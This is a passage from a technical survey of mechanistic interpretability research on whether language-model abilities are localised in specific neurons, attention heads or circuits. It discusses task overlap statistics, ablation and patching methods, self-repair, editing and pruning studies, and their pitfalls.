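Each task has between 204 and 2,664 minimal pairs. The six models, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, have 24 to 123 billion parameters. Han and colleagues used a model for a task only if it answered both prompts correctly on at least 60% of the pairs, and they discarded the other pairs. They then scored every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt, summed the scores over the remaining pairs, and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive sums, or 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

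To compare two lists A and B, they used the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Averaged over the six models, it was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. In every model, the overlap was higher within a domain than between domains, by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9.

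Han and colleagues also gave the overlaps, without the domain labels, to a clustering algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups. The groups nearly matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. This index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

### How much overlap chance would produce

Suppose two lists each contain a random share f of a model's N neurons. On average they have f²N neurons in common and together cover (2f − f²)N, so the expected overlap is about

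J = f²N / (2f − f²)N = f / (2 − f)

For f = 0.1%, the overlap expected by chance is 0.05%, so the 3.0% overlap between domains is about sixty times higher. In Mistral-Small-24B, two random lists of 1,311 neurons would share one or two. An average pair of tasks from different domains shares about 80, and an average pair from the same domain shares about 260.

Two tasks in the same domain share 260 out of 1,311 neurons (20%), while two tasks in different domains share 80 (6%). Han and colleagues call the neurons of different domains "largely distinct", but the neurons of two tasks in the same domain are also largely distinct. The finding shows that tasks overlap more within a domain than across domains. It doesn't show that each domain has a set of neurons that all its tasks use and no other task does.

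Random draws from the whole model understate the overlap expected by chance, because the top neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers. If they all came from one-fifth of the network, the chance overlap would be 0.25%, still far below 3.0%.

The tasks probably also share more neurons than the measured overlap shows, because a neuron that two tasks both need appears on neither list if its activation is the same for both halves of each minimal pair.

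The cut-off matters even more. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with shorter and longer lists, and the formula above gives the chance level for each.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Expected by chance | Within ÷ across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 2.1 |
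| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 1.4 |

Han and colleagues' better explanation for the decline in the ratio is that the highest-scoring neurons are the most specialised, and the ones below them serve many kinds of task. They also point out that longer lists overlap more by chance, but that explains little of the decline. Subtracting the chance level from both overlaps in the last row leaves 11.5% and 7.6%, a ratio of only 1.5.

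### Removing another task's neurons

Overlap compares estimates, so Han and colleagues also intervened. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they

1. took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, the source;
2. ran the model on the original prompts of the other task, the target;
3. overwrote the source task's neurons with their values from the target task's alternative prompts;
4. measured how much accuracy the model lost on the target task.

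The average loss was 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives each domain's results, with losses in percentage points.

| Domain of the source task | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
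| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the overall average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points. The evidence is strongest for language, whose neurons hardly affect anything else, and weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

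The type of ablation greatly affects the size of these losses, but not their pattern. In Qwen2.5-32B, overwriting the neurons of one formal reasoning task with alternative values lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to their means lowered scores by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered scores by 6.2. For physical and social reasoning, the losses from means and zeros were all below 4 points. Only alternative values push the model towards the wrong answer, so apparently the selected neurons can change the answer on related tasks, but the model can mostly do those tasks without them.

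Unlike the main experiment, mean and zero ablation can reveal that a task depends on neurons whose values its minimal pairs don't change. They lowered scores on tasks in other domains by less than one point on average, so the neurons at the top of one domain's lists matter little elsewhere. This doesn't hold for longer lists. When the top 5% of neurons were given alternative values, Qwen2.5-32B lost 43 points on tasks in the same domain and almost 17 on tasks in other domains.

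### Abilities or prompt formats?

Tasks in the same domain often resemble each other in ways unrelated to the ability being tested. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, which gives two example scenarios with their answers and then a third scenario for the model to complete. Pairs drawn from these seven make up 21 of the domain's 36 pairs of tasks. Both prompts in a minimal pair contain the same examples, so neurons that respond only to the template score zero. But a neuron that matches the new scenario to one of the two labelled examples would score highly on all seven tasks, whether the subject was buoyancy or temperature.

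Three of the social tasks also use two labelled examples. If matching to examples explains the overlap, the seven physical tasks should share more neurons with these three than with the other six social tasks. Physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains, which is consistent with this explanation, but that figure is an average over all its tasks, so it doesn't show whether the overlap is greater with these three.

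Han and colleagues used two controls for superficial similarity. The first repeats the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which gets both prompts right on 77% of the language pairs but on only 3 to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. Overlap in GPT-2 was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. The data and the method therefore don't produce the four groups by themselves. However, GPT-2 usually ranks the same answer higher on both prompts, so its output hardly reflects the contrast between them. A model that can't use labelled examples would not have neurons for matching to them either, so this control can't distinguish a shared ability from a shared format.

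For the second control, they clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures of similarity. The best measure, which used a neural network to compare the meanings of sentences, gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the 0.78 from neuron overlap. They then predicted the neuron overlap of each pair of tasks from the similarity of the prompts and whether the tasks belonged to the same domain. With the three cruder measures, being in the same domain raised the predicted overlap by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations. With the sentence measure, the increase was only 0.14, though still statistically significant. A measure that also captured the prompt format and the type of answer might reduce the effect further.

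Some contrasts also leave out the reasoning that the task is supposed to test. One logic problem states "U or W" and "not U", then asks which is right, "not W" or "W". The alternative prompt asks which is wrong. The model has to infer W in both cases, so a neuron that represents this conclusion has much the same activation on both prompts and gets a low score. The high scores go to neurons that use "right" or "wrong" to choose the answer. Two more of the four logic tasks have the same design, including one with syllogisms in symbols. The two physical tasks outside the shared template make similar changes, such as "easier to stack" to "harder to stack".

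Scoring only the last token restricts the lists further. While processing "duck", the model may already work out that a hollow rubber duck floats. The neurons active at the last token would then only retrieve that result and turn it into a word.

The comparison with the brain needs separate evidence. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains by what neuroscientists know about each brain network in general, and they acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in brains. They also fixed the number of groups at four in advance, so the algorithm had to produce four. The best support for their interpretation is that code and arithmetic share many neurons, since the two look quite different as text but engage the same brain network. Still, a test of brain-like organisation should include tasks that would be grouped one way by brain network and another way by ordinary similarity.

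### Grammar compared with other abilities

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found much weaker grouping in a smaller study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, which compared five "formal" tasks with five "functional" ones in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They use "formal" to mean getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meanings. They count arithmetic and logic, which Han and colleagues call formal reasoning, as functional.

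Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for each task with EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between the two prompts. They added edges between attention heads and MLP blocks until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The median Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks, and 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. If the models had a separate language system, the overlap between two formal tasks should have been far higher than the overlap between a formal and a functional task.

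A low Jaccard index can partly reflect a difference in circuit size. The agreement circuit contains 0.71% of the model's edges on average, and the circuit for a task about the colours of objects contains 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be only about 0.24.

The index also counts every edge equally, regardless of how much it matters to the task. Hanna and colleagues therefore tried a second measure, cross-task faithfulness. They ran one task with only another task's circuit intact and measured how much performance remained. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the two kinds. Clustering on this measure put all five formal tasks in one group. These results suggest a division between grammar and other abilities, although a typical grammar circuit recovers only about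 a tenth of the performance on another grammar task.

The choice of unit probably explains some of the disagreement with Han and colleagues. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's MLP blocks, and two tasks that use the same block count as sharing it even if they use different neurons inside it. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis on what they call neurons, but these are single coordinates of the vectors that heads and MLP blocks add to the residual stream. Such coordinates are a poor substitute for MLP neurons, for the reason given in the rotation argument. The circuits made of these coordinates were no sparser than the ones made of whole heads and blocks.

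*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits built from different units, across six tasks and five models. When the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit did only slightly more damage than removing another task's. The difference was 0.7 points of accuracy with EAP-IG scores and 5.4 with RelP. When the circuits were made of MLP neurons, removing the task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's. This supports Han and colleagues' choice of neurons as the unit.

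Li and Subramani also found that neuron lists vary greatly from prompt to prompt, which is a weakness. They took the top 10% of neurons for each prompt, then looked for neurons that made the list on at least half of a task's prompts. In the median case, these recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a prompt's list. Removing them still did much more damage than removing random neurons, but a list summed over a thousand prompts is a poor guide to most of the neurons the model uses on any one prompt.

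The scoring method also had a large effect. For the same task, the neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had a Jaccard overlap of 0.16. Han and colleagues found an overlap of 0.129 between different tasks in the same domain. The two studies selected neurons differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but changing the method may change which neurons are selected about as much as changing the task does.

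### Finding attention heads by random knockouts

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for abilities in attention heads rather than neurons, without using gradients. Their method borrows from compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of the signal's entries are zero.

1. Set a small random selection of heads to zero, and measure the model's accuracy on about 100 test questions.
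2. Repeat this with other selections, chosen so that each head is switched off about equally often.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the accuracy from which heads were off.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

Let Φ_ij be 1 if head j was off in run i and 0 otherwise, let y_i be the accuracy in that run, and let M be the number of runs. Step 3 chooses a baseline β and an effect x_j for each head to minimise

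(1/2M) Σ_i (y_i − β − Σ_j Φ_ij x_j)² + λ Σ_j |x_j|

The second term is the L1 penalty also used in sparse NMF. It sets most of the effects to zero, and without it the problem would have no unique solution. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues estimated the effects of 1,024 heads from 100 runs. About 20 heads were switched off in each run, so each head was off only about twice. The method can work only if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

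Removing five of the 784 heads in Qwen 2.5 7B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 60.5 points, and average accuracy on four general benchmarks by 1.0 point. Removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the same scores by 40.6 points and 1.0 point. Without the same five heads, Llama's accuracy on a separate set of short arithmetic problems also fell by 60.2 points. Removing five random heads from Llama lowered its GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points.

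The size of the effect varied widely. Removing the coding heads lowered the three Llama models' scores on a programming test by only 7 to 12 points. Qwen 2.5 14B lost 23.3 points on GSM8K, less than either of the smaller Qwen models, which does not fit Bair and colleagues' suggestion that larger models localise abilities more strongly.

These heads are task-specific partly because of how Bair and colleagues selected them. Their search also found "universal heads" that many tasks need, and they removed these from the lists. Switching off one such head, in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on coding and 38 on the general benchmarks. Mathematics therefore depends both on some heads that most other tasks don't need and on heads that nearly all tasks need. The five mathematics heads are not sufficient on their own, since the model did badly when Bair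 and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others.

The list of five heads is less stable than the loss of accuracy. With 100 runs, the method recovered on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when Bair and colleagues switched off each head individually. Two heads account for most of the loss in Llama 3.1 8B, and removing only those two lowers accuracy by about 35 points. Earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. They may therefore pass the numbers to the neurons that do the calculation, which would make the heads and the neurons different parts of the same mechanism.

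Bair and colleagues also found a clear case in which heads that seemed to support an ability were tied to the test format instead. They searched for heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smallest Llama models, the three subjects shared one or two dominant heads. Removing one of these heads reduced accuracy on the three subjects to roughly the level of guessing. It had the same effect on MMLU, a general knowledge test with the same multiple-choice format, but left other benchmarks largely unaffected. If they had tested only the three hazardous subjects, they could easily have concluded that these heads held dangerous knowledge.

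### Sharing that pairwise overlaps cannot show

A table of pairwise overlaps doesn't show which neurons the tasks share. Suppose three tasks have 100 neurons each and every pair shares 20, so every Jaccard index is 20/180, or about 0.11. The table would be the same whether all three tasks share the same 20 neurons or each pair shares a different 20, with no neuron common to all three. In the first case, removing the 20 shared neurons could impair all three tasks.

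Many tasks can share the same neurons. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes neurons that rank in the top 0.5% for all seven of the tasks it studies, and removes them to isolate the neurons specific to each task. This is a sensible first step, but it still counts a neuron that serves six of the seven tasks as task-specific.

Factorisation can also describe tasks that share only some of their neurons, because a task can use several factors at once. For this analysis, the table of attribution scores has one column per task instead of one per minimal pair, and each entry is a neuron's total score over the task's pairs.

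Six of Han and colleagues' tasks make a good example, because they cover addition, syllogisms and propositional logic, each once in symbols and once in words. Suppose that each subject has its own 60 neurons and each format has its own 40, all with equal scores. These numbers are invented. Five factors then reproduce the table exactly:

| Factor | Addition, symbols | Addition, words | Syllogisms, symbols | Syllogisms, words | Propositional logic, symbols | Propositional logic, words |
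|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (60 neurons) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Syllogisms (60) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Propositional logic (60) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Symbols (40) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Words (40) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two addition tasks have a Jaccard overlap of 60/140, or 0.43, while addition in symbols and syllogisms in symbols have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25. A clustering algorithm that puts each task in one group would therefore pair the tasks by subject, and the result would look like three separate abilities. This description would leave out the neurons for symbols and words, even though they make up 40% of every list.

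Factorising all 46 tasks together could help settle the question about templates. A factor that was strong on the seven physical and three social tasks with labelled examples, but absent from the other physical tasks, would suggest that the factor reflects the format. A factor that was strong on all nine physical tasks and weak elsewhere would be much better evidence for physical reasoning. The number of factors would have to be well below 46, since otherwise the algorithm could assign each task its own factor and fit the table perfectly without finding anything the tasks share.

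Other experiments suggest that different abilities partly share neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses six tasks that test whether a model follows instructions. Restoring the 2,000 neurons found for one task usually helped that task most, but it also helped the others somewhat. The paper describes this as "partial sharing rather than fully isolated circuits".

A component that two tasks share may do different things in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which points in a small network were connected, then varied only the question. One question was whether a path led from A to C through B, and another was whether a direct link joined A to C. In one small model, the same change to one attention head affected a later head more than twice as much under the second question as under the first. In Gemma 2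 9B and Qwen3 14B, Mohapatra and Bassett also edited an early activation so that the model answered about a different fact from the one in the prompt's question. The same later heads then responded to that fact. These experiments concern attention heads, but a neuron on two tasks' lists could change its role in the same way, and neither a Jaccard index nor a factor's strength would reveal it.

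## Why an important component may not be where the ability is located

Suppose a researcher gives every MLP neuron an attribution score for subject-verb agreement and concludes that the ability is located in the 200 neurons at the top of the list. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. A high score means that intervening on the component changes the output.
2. If intervening on a component changes the output, the component carries the ability, meaning that it does some of the work that the ability consists of.
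3. If a component carries the ability, the ability is located there and not elsewhere.

Numerical error in the scores can make premise 1 false, but a researcher can check for this by patching the top neurons. More accurate scores don't resolve the objections to premises 2 and 3, because the same objections apply to real patching and ablation.

### Source and relay

A component can affect the output just by passing on what another component computed. In "The keys on the table", for instance, patching an attention head that copies the plural from "keys" to "table" would change the verb the model predicts, even though an earlier neuron detected the plural. The agreement head that Yao and colleagues patched in Pythia-1b may work the same way.

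*Weight Patching* describes a way to separate relays from sources using two versions of a model, a base model and one trained further to follow instructions, both run on the same prompt. In its form of activation patching, the researcher copies one component's activation from the trained model into the base model. In weight patching, the researcher copies the component's weights instead, so the component has to compute its activation from the base model's own residual stream. A pure relay does well under activation patching, because the copied activation already contains what earlier components in the trained model computed, but badly under weight patching, because the base model's residual stream lacks the information it would pass on.

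Both experiments use the same metric. It relies on a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. If F measures how closely the residual stream aligns with that direction, the score of component c is

E(c) = (F(base model with c copied in) − F(base model)) / (F(trained model) − F(base model))

A score of 1 means that copying this one component closes the whole gap between the models.

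Activation patching in Llama 3.2 3B ranked attention heads in the middle layers highest for an instruction to write in capital letters, while weight patching ranked MLP neurons in early layers highest. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring the same heads in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons did better on both tests. The heads were therefore necessary but not sufficient, as one would expect if they were relays. Tracing back from the 20 highest-ranked heads also led to many of the same early neurons, with an average overlap of 25 to 51% depending on the instruction.

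The word "source" has a narrow meaning here, because weight patching can only find what instruction training changed. If the base model could already write in capitals and training only taught it when to do so, weight patching would find only what triggers the capitals. The comparison also slightly disadvantages heads, because the method copies all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, since several heads can share the others.

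Carrying the plural from "keys" to "table" can reasonably be counted as part of agreement, in which case the head does carry the ability. But the ability is then located in a whole pathway rather than in the component with the highest score. The same head might also carry different information for other tasks. When Mohapatra and Bassett changed which fact an early activation pointed to, the same later heads responded to the new fact.

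### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Researchers sometimes patch a direction in activation space, a weighted mixture of neurons, instead of a single neuron. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

Their toy network has one input, x, and three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy x, unit 2 is always 0, and the output is

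0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3)

The network therefore outputs x, and unit 3 does all the work. With x = 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and with x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Now patch the second run into the first, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of units 1 and 2. The patch adds 2 to each of them:

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

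This direction gets its variation from unit 1, which has no influence on the output, and its influence from unit 2, which never changes in a normal run. Yet the output is 5, as it would be if the direction carried x.

Attribution scores for single neurons avoid this problem because each score multiplies a neuron's own change by its own gradient. If x = 5 is the original input and x = 1 the alternative, units 1 and 2 both score 0 and unit 3 scores 4, but the misleading direction, scored as a whole, also gets 4. Factors from a factorisation can have the same problem because they are mixtures of neurons. A researcher who patches a factor should check that the neurons whose activations change are also the ones with large gradients.

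Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 on the IOI task. They used gradient descent to search one MLP layer for a direction that would control whether the model chose the first or second name. They found one that seemed to work, although earlier researchers had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix W_out turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so the activations can vary between prompts along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. They found a direction there for the same information and confirmed its role with further experiments.

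In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion and to the test for it. The test removes the part of a direction that the next matrix ignores and checks whether the patch still works. They applied the test to unit 3 in the toy network, and the same formula gives a result for the misleading mixture.

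| Direction patched | Output after the full patch | Output when only the part that reaches the output is patched |
|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 mixed | 5 | 2.6 |
| Unit 3 | 5 | 1.8 |

This test makes unit 3, which does the computation, look worse than the misleading mixture. But removing part of a direction also shortens it, and Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder to full length. The rescaling brings the output back to 5 in both rows, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make unit 3 look even worse. The toy example therefore doesn't discredit the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it, but it doesn't support the test either, because the misleading mixture also passes.

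Wu and colleagues' better objection is that, in GPT-2, patches in the MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, while the unpatched model gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues relied on changes in the logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example as evidence of "latent causal structure". That may be the right name, but the model does not use a latent pathway to carry out the task in a normal run.

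### Ablations that do general damage

A component can also look important because removing it puts the model into a state it never normally enters. Most interventions do this to some extent. In the toy network, patching unit 3 alone gives the state (1, 0, 5), which no input produces. How much performance drops depends on how later layers process the unfamiliar state.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into thousands of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing all but one of the last attention block's relevant output pieces lowers this only to 0.498, while removing the remaining piece essentially destroys the prediction. Braun and colleagues think this piece sets the usual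 size of the activations that later parts receive. It would rank near the top in importance for closing brackets, and probably for many other tasks.

Testing other tasks can expose this kind of damage. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) used attribution patching and other methods to choose ten components of Llama 3.2 1B for each task, and corrupted them with noise. They then measured the model's average accuracy on 24 other tasks and calculated its perplexity, which is higher when it is worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives their results for IOI.

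| Intervention | Loss of accuracy on IOI | Accuracy on the other tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 50% | 11.1 |
| Noise in components chosen by attribution patching | 30 points | 25% | 19.7 |
| Noise in components chosen by causal tracing | 38 points | 4% | 104 |
| Fu and colleagues' trained edit | 43 points | 49% | 11.2 |

The trained edit also changes only ten components, but it slightly adjusts their weights instead of adding noise. Training rewards the edit for making the right and wrong answers equally likely, and penalises it for disturbing the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues conclude that abilities occupy small subspaces spread over many components.

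The comparison is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because only the trained edit was penalised for side effects and noise is a crude way to remove a component. The damage also varied by task. On moral reasoning, removing the components found by attribution patching lowered accuracy by 22 points and left accuracy on the other tasks at 47%. Still, in the IOI experiment, the loss of accuracy would have been poor evidence that the ten components carried that ability in particular. General damage is a less plausible explanation for the results of the 46-task study, where mean and zero ablation hardly affected tasks in other domains.

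### Components that compensate

Even if a component carries an ability, other components may be able to replace it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ablated one attention layer at a time while language models recalled facts, and found that another layer would compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so encourages backups to develop.

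When later components compensate for a removed component, it looks less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the task metric, and removing it causes later components to add 1.5 more. The metric then falls by only 0.5. A component that contributes a lot in a normal run can therefore rank below one that contributes less but has no replacement.

The effect isn't specific to factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it after ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes added more than the head had contributed. This variation makes the repair hard to correct for, because no fixed multiplier would convert an ablation score into the head's normal contribution.

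They describe two mechanisms, neither of which requires a second copy of the ability. First, the model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. If removing a head shortens the stream's vector from 10 to 9, rescaling makes every other contribution about 11% larger. Second, a few neurons normally push down the answer the model favours. When the head is removed, they push it down less, so the answer recovers part of its lead. McGrath and colleagues had also found that late MLP layers push down the most likely token. Compensation is therefore evidence that a low score can be misleading, but not that the ability is stored twice.

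Layers also oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. If both outputs have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first added. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

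The second layer also corrects more when the first one writes more. If a researcher weakens a layer, the next layer has less to correct, and some of what looks like compensation may just be this routine correction getting smaller. Correction was most frequent on tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation, so it could matter for studies of arithmetic. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work on patching, so results from GPT-2 may not carry over to Llama or Gemma.

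Compensation by other components doesn't make a high score less credible, because the metric fell despite it. But a researcher can't conclude from that score that the ability is not elsewhere, because components that can replace each other may all look unimportant when removed one at a time, like the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues linked to the word "an".

### Editing without localisation

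For a time, successful edits looked like the best evidence for localisation. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that mattered for recalling a fact, then changed the fact the model recalled by editing MLP weights in those layers. If editing a layer's weights changes the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower, it seems natural to conclude that the layer stores the fact.

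*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. Edits could work well in layers where tracing gave little evidence that the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit alone doesn't show that the chosen layer was necessary or the best option. It also doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for localisation is stronger.

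Makelov and colleagues later offered an explanation. The edits add a rank-one matrix to the weights, which has almost the same effect as patching a single direction. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the inference more directly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness instead of facts. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

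1. They trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell truthful answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads where it was most accurate.
2. They added a fixed vector to those heads' outputs while the model generated answers, and did the same with 16 heads chosen at random.
3. They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and false answers.

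With the fixed vectors, the selected heads did far better than random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). With trained edits, the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but random heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch also trained edits on single heads. Five of the 24 heads they drew at random worked as well as the 16 selected heads, and none of the five had scored highly with the classifier.

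The fixed vectors had favoured the selected heads for a reason that has little to do with location. Both the choice of heads and the vectors came from the same activations, so a head where the classifier did badly probably got a poor vector too. The selected heads kept only a small advantage, and only in choosing between the ready-made true and false answers that come with the questions.

This result covers one concept in one model, and Wang and Veitch chose the heads with a classifier, not with attribution patching. But the lesson applies to steering and trained edits generally, including the one in *SCALPEL*. Optimisation can install a behaviour in many places, so success in one place is weak evidence about where the behaviour was before. The same reasoning answers part of the criticism of causal tracing, which is meant to identify the layers a model uses to recall a fact. It could identify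 those layers correctly even if another layer is easier to edit.

### Pruning a model down to one skill

If abilities had separate locations, researchers should be able to cut a general model down to a single skill by deleting everything else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, partly because narrow models could be safer and cheaper to run.

They delete components in groups of weights. For an MLP neuron, the group g contains the weights into and out of the neuron. For a residual-stream dimension, it contains every weight in the model that reads from that dimension or writes to it. The ablation score of a group is the absolute change in the model's average prediction loss L on the wanted task when they set those weights to zero. The attribution score estimates this change from a single gradient:

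attribution score = | Σ_(i in g) θ_i × ∂L/∂θ_i |

This is the first-order estimate used in attribution patching, but applied to weights θ_i instead of activations, with zero as the replacement value. It doesn't use minimal pairs, so a component can score highly for anything that helps the model predict the text.

Michaud and colleagues began with small networks trained on artificial tasks. Each input is a string of bits, some of which select a task. A simple task is to decide whether a particular few of the other bits contain an odd number of ones. When several tasks are selected, the network has to decide whether all their bits together contain an odd number of ones. In one experiment, 27 of 40 networks learned a combination of four simple tasks when their training also included the simple tasks separately, and none of 40 learned it when it didn't. The likely reason is that the networks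 solve the simple tasks first and then combine the results. The combined skill would then also use the neurons for the simple skills, so none of these skills would have a separate location.

They then trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks and tried to delete one while keeping the other. Accuracy on the wanted family fell quickly as they removed neurons, although a little retraining restored it. In many networks, retraining could also bring back some of the unwanted skill. How entangled the two skills were depended on the random seed, so networks with the same data and architecture could differ in whether their skills were separable.

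The researchers also made the skills more separable by training the networks further on the wanted tasks, with a penalty that pushed all the weights of a neuron towards zero together. They could then remove more neurons without hurting the wanted skill, and could not recover the unwanted one. So a skill can have a compact location if training rewards one, but ordinary training does not specifically reward one.

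They used Llama 3.2 1B as the real language model and chose predicting Python code as the skill to keep. They first checked the attribution scores against ablation on a batch of Python documents. The correlation between the logarithms of the two scores was 0.80 for MLP neurons and 0.05 for residual-stream dimensions. Even premise 1 therefore fails for residual-stream dimensions, because the attribution score barely predicts the effect of deleting one. This is probably because deleting a dimension changes weights in every layer at once, while a gradient describes the effect of a small change.

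Michaud and colleagues next deleted the components with the lowest attribution scores, or the same number at random for comparison, and retrained the model on Python. Choosing by score did better at first, but the advantage disappeared with retraining. In one case they removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the residual-stream dimensions. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. They conclude that the neurons don't seem to divide into "Python" and "non-Python" ones, at least not in a way that can be found with these scores.

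Still, the early advantage shows that the scores did identify neurons the model was using before retraining. The later result shows that the rest of the model could learn to work without them. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to remove an ability permanently, but it doesn't refute a claim about how the original model works.

Predicting Python is also a very broad skill, since code contains English comments, names, numbers and brackets. A narrower ability might have given a clearer separation, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a better pruning method might too. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure which abilities outside Python the pruned models had lost.

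### Ablations chosen by an adversary

Tests of sufficiency usually keep a set of components and replace everything else with one kind of value, such as zeros or means. A small set can pass such a test because the effects of the replaced components happen to cancel out. Suppose component A adds 3 to the metric and component B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant, but removing only A lowers the metric by 3.

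Braun and colleagues therefore let an optimiser choose the ablation. It can scale each piece outside the set to any strength from zero to full, and it looks for the combination that does the most damage. If those pieces don't matter, no combination should do much damage.

They tried this on "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small set of pieces that would preserve this prediction, once with an ordinary test and once with the adversary. The table shows the probability of "her" for each set.

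| Set kept | Everything else removed | Everything else weakened at random | Everything else weakened by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces, found with the ordinary test | 0.895 | 0.969 | less than 0.0005 |
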